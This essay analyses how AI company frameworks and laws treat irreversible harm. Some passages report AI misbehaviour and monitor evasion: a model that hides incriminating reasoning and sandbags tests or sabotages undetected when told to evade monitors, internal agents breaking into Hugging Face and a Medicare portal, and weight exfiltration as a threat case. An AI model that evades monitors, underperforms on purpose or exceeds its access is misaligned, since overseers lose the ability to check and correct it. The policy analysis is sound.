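Suppose a new driving system would prevent 100 deaths a month, and a regulator wants three more months of tests. The delay would result in 300 deaths that the system would have prevented. If the tests have a 10% chance of finding a fault that would kill 200 people before a recall, they would save 20 lives on average. The regulator should approve the system and watch it closely.

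Suppose a biology model would also save 100 lives a month, but three months of tests have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing an outbreak that would kill a million people. The tests would save 1,000 lives on average, while 300 people would die because of the delay, so the delay is worthwhile. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were one in ten thousand, the tests would save only 100 lives on average, and the delay would do more harm than good.

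Cautious regulators could justify almost any delay by imagining a large enough disaster, while an impatient developer could dismiss almost any risk as speculative. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that preventive rules can easily be too broad for a technology with so many uses. The harm from delay is also harder to see. Journalists can interview a family whose relative died in a self-driving car, but nobody can identify the people an earlier release would have saved.

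A regulator that imposes a delay can limit both errors by stating which harm worries it, which test would change its mind, and when it will decide. If nobody runs the test within the three months, the public will have borne the burden of the delay without learning anything.

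## Do AI laws and company policies treat irreversible harm differently?

Prevention matters most when nobody can repair the harm, and one voluntary policy comes close to being strictest about such harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI considers whether a harm could be remedied when it decides how closely to guard against it. But in the document it publishes to meet its legal duties, OpenAI measures risks mainly by how many people they could kill or how much money they could cost.

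### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

OpenAI tests its most capable models for a short list of dangers before release. A danger gets onto the list if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the model to the harm;
- OpenAI can measure the abilities that would make the harm possible;
- the harm could be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars;
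- nobody could already cause it in the same way, at the same scale and cost, without advanced AI;
- the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable".

A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately, or if no feasible remedy exists. In the formula from the previous section, either *d* (the chance of catching the mistake in time) or *r* (the recoverable share of the loss) would be close to zero.

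OpenAI lists three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It gave the third its own category partly because the harm might be impossible to remedy. If models improved fast enough, new risks could appear before the company's oversight caught them.

OpenAI took persuasion off the list in the same update. It now bans political manipulation, monitors for it and investigates misuse, so it relies much more on responding after release. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't specify which one it fails. Persuasion probably meets the last criterion in at least some cases, because elections are hard to rerun. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split on the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

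OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have strong enough safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert design a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

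Under the framework, OpenAI may also have to reassess a model it already offers as a service before publishing its weights, and its testers should consider retraining the model as an outsider could. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. This is a stronger reason for caution with published weights than with a hosted model, which OpenAI could still withdraw.

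Some safeguards that OpenAI may rely on are a form of recovery. One is to monitor users and stop those who misuse a model before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm". This could work against a cyberattack that takes two weeks and hundreds of requests, but it would do little about a single answer that contained everything an attacker needed.

### What California and the EU ask for

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. METR, which evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, quotes a clause requiring the framework to describe the thresholds used to identify catastrophic capabilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds itself.

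The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat more specific. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. The company should therefore have a warning threshold in place before the model reaches it. Signatories may add other measures, so they could consider reversibility, but the clause on tiers doesn't require it.

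OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to both. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in the voluntary framework, so OpenAI has to consider many more harms. But a harm above either threshold counts whether or not it is reversible.

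Before release, OpenAI estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and doesn't deploy the model if that risk is too high. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. That approach is sensible for irreversible harm, but OpenAI applies it to other harms too.

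OpenAI has a legal duty to follow the second document because it designated that document as its framework under the California law. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the criterion about irremediable harm, seems to remain a voluntary promise. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

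### What Anthropic and Google promise

When METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025, all twelve included safeguards for deployed models and eleven included security for model weights. Only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and only eight for halting development. The missing conditions are a serious gap, because stopping is the only precaution left when a company can't make an irreversible harm unlikely enough.

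Google DeepMind's policy at that time used "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Whether a model reached one depended on what it could do and how bad the result could be. Anthropic's policy paired each capability threshold with the safeguards the company would need. Its lower threshold for weapons was the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education. Both policies included security for model weights and conditions for halting.

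Anthropic has since replaced that version. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new one abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats when it considers what might happen if a model used inside the company acted against its developers' intentions. It concludes that catastrophic harm of either kind is "likely to be mitigated".

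The company's controls also fall into two groups: asynchronous monitoring, which examines what models have already done, and blocking interventions, which work beforehand and include isolated test environments and classifiers that stop an action. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, reading the logs the next morning would be too late, so the case about irreversible threats has to rely mainly on blocking interventions or on monitoring fast enough to interrupt the action.

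### What OpenAI did when a model became Critical

OpenAI's rule had its first real test in summer 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Further tests confirmed that Astra had them. It found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. During a test about known flaws, it also discovered and used two that nobody had reported.

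Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it seems to have slowed development more than halted it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. The break-in prompted the two-week pause, not the Critical rating.

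OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, may catch some of the remaining 8.5%, so the share that succeeds could be lower. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough for release.

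It also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the July break-in. In a simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI had designed the test and trained Astra to respect such limits.

The monitoring results in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) were less reassuring. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Hidden underperformance makes tests before release less reliable, and unnoticed sabotage weakens the response afterwards. OpenAI found these problems mostly by instructing the model to misbehave, so they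 don't show that it would do so unprompted.

### What has to happen after an incident

OpenAI's published incident response plan has three main stages. First, the company learns of a problem, which may come from its monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge its severity and alert the relevant teams. Finally, those teams look for the cause and contain the damage, and OpenAI works out whether it has to tell the authorities. If it does, it promises to tell them "within the required deadlines".

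The plan as published has no faster track for harm that is about to become irreversible. That is unfortunate, because an early, incomplete report is most useful in such cases, as it would have been after the Medicare break-in. If model weights leaked, hospitals and banks that were told promptly could hurry their security updates. If the leak concerned a new pathogen, DNA suppliers could start checking orders for it.

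Some of the rules may also be triggered by the wrong event, external deployment. OpenAI's legal framework covers models deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases that involve getting around oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in internal tests. Calvin similarly criticizes Anthropic, saying that its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. The High and Critical rules in OpenAI's voluntary framework are better in this respect because they can require safeguards before release.

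At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends what to do about a dangerous model, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. None of these people is independent of the company. The US government showed in June that it could force a withdrawal, but it had to use export controls. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress might have made this harder. Calvin argues that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's AI. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Mowshowitz thought the bill had good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing.

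| Document | What the developer has to do | Prevention or recovery? | Separate treatment of irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Add safeguards before release, or during development if the model is Critical | Mainly prevention | Yes, when choosing which dangers to track |
| OpenAI's framework for California and the EU | Keep risk acceptable before release, then contain and report incidents | Both | No, it defines risks by size |
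| Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it | Add safeguards when a model reaches a critical level | Mainly prevention | Not in the definition of those levels |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Nothing directly; it argues that existing controls are enough | Both | Yes, with a separate argument |

### Can outsiders trust these assurances?

All of this depends on companies judging their own models correctly. METR has checked some of Anthropic's judgments, with mixed results.

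In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, as low, up from "very low" in February. METR assessed that rating on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

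An assurance that a model is safe because it can't do much damage may not hold for a more capable one, and Anthropic might learn this too late to prevent an irreversible harm. The reviewers also saw examples, left out of the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

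METR had much better access for a second project, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both organisations had seen the evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it.

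An earlier review shows another weakness. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about that model, but nobody could have had it before release. If a model's first serious failure might be irreversible, a company can't safely release it to gather this kind of evidence.

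There were also operational failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Amodei has cited Anthropic's strong biological safeguards as proof that it accepts commercial costs for safety, and they may well be strong when they are on. But if a contractor had obtained real help with a weapon in those eleven months, switching the filters back on would not have undone the disclosure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses that the company disclosed in August, including unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

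Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these failures, and a company that reported none may have had just as many. But a policy that looks preventive provides much less protection if the company takes eleven months to correct a gap in it.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to check for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Periodic assessments would also cover internal models, which the public may never see.

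### The case for flexible rules

Nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well enough to write a fixed rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on an alignment test when training has only taught its model to pass that test. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, companies might have to keep running them long after they stopped being informative. Cotra proposes making more of the evidence public so that standards can develop.

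Amodei thinks Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that advanced AI can be built responsibly, and that this works far better if the company stays at the frontier. If it promised to stop even when its rivals didn't, it could lose that position. This is a reasonable worry, but it also gives the company a constant reason to decide that the evidence isn't quite bad enough to stop.

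Flexibility seems easier to justify for harms that people can repair. If OpenAI sets its limits on flattery too loosely, it can tighten them next month, but a company that loosens its rules on weapons or the security of its model weights may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Rules could leave the technical tests flexible and set firm requirements for the parts that don't depend on new science, such as who must receive a warning, how soon, and who outside the company can stop a release.

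OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause applies the idea of marginal risk, and its reasoning is sound within limits. But published weights stay public, so a single careless release could give every company with such a clause a permanent reason to lower its standards.
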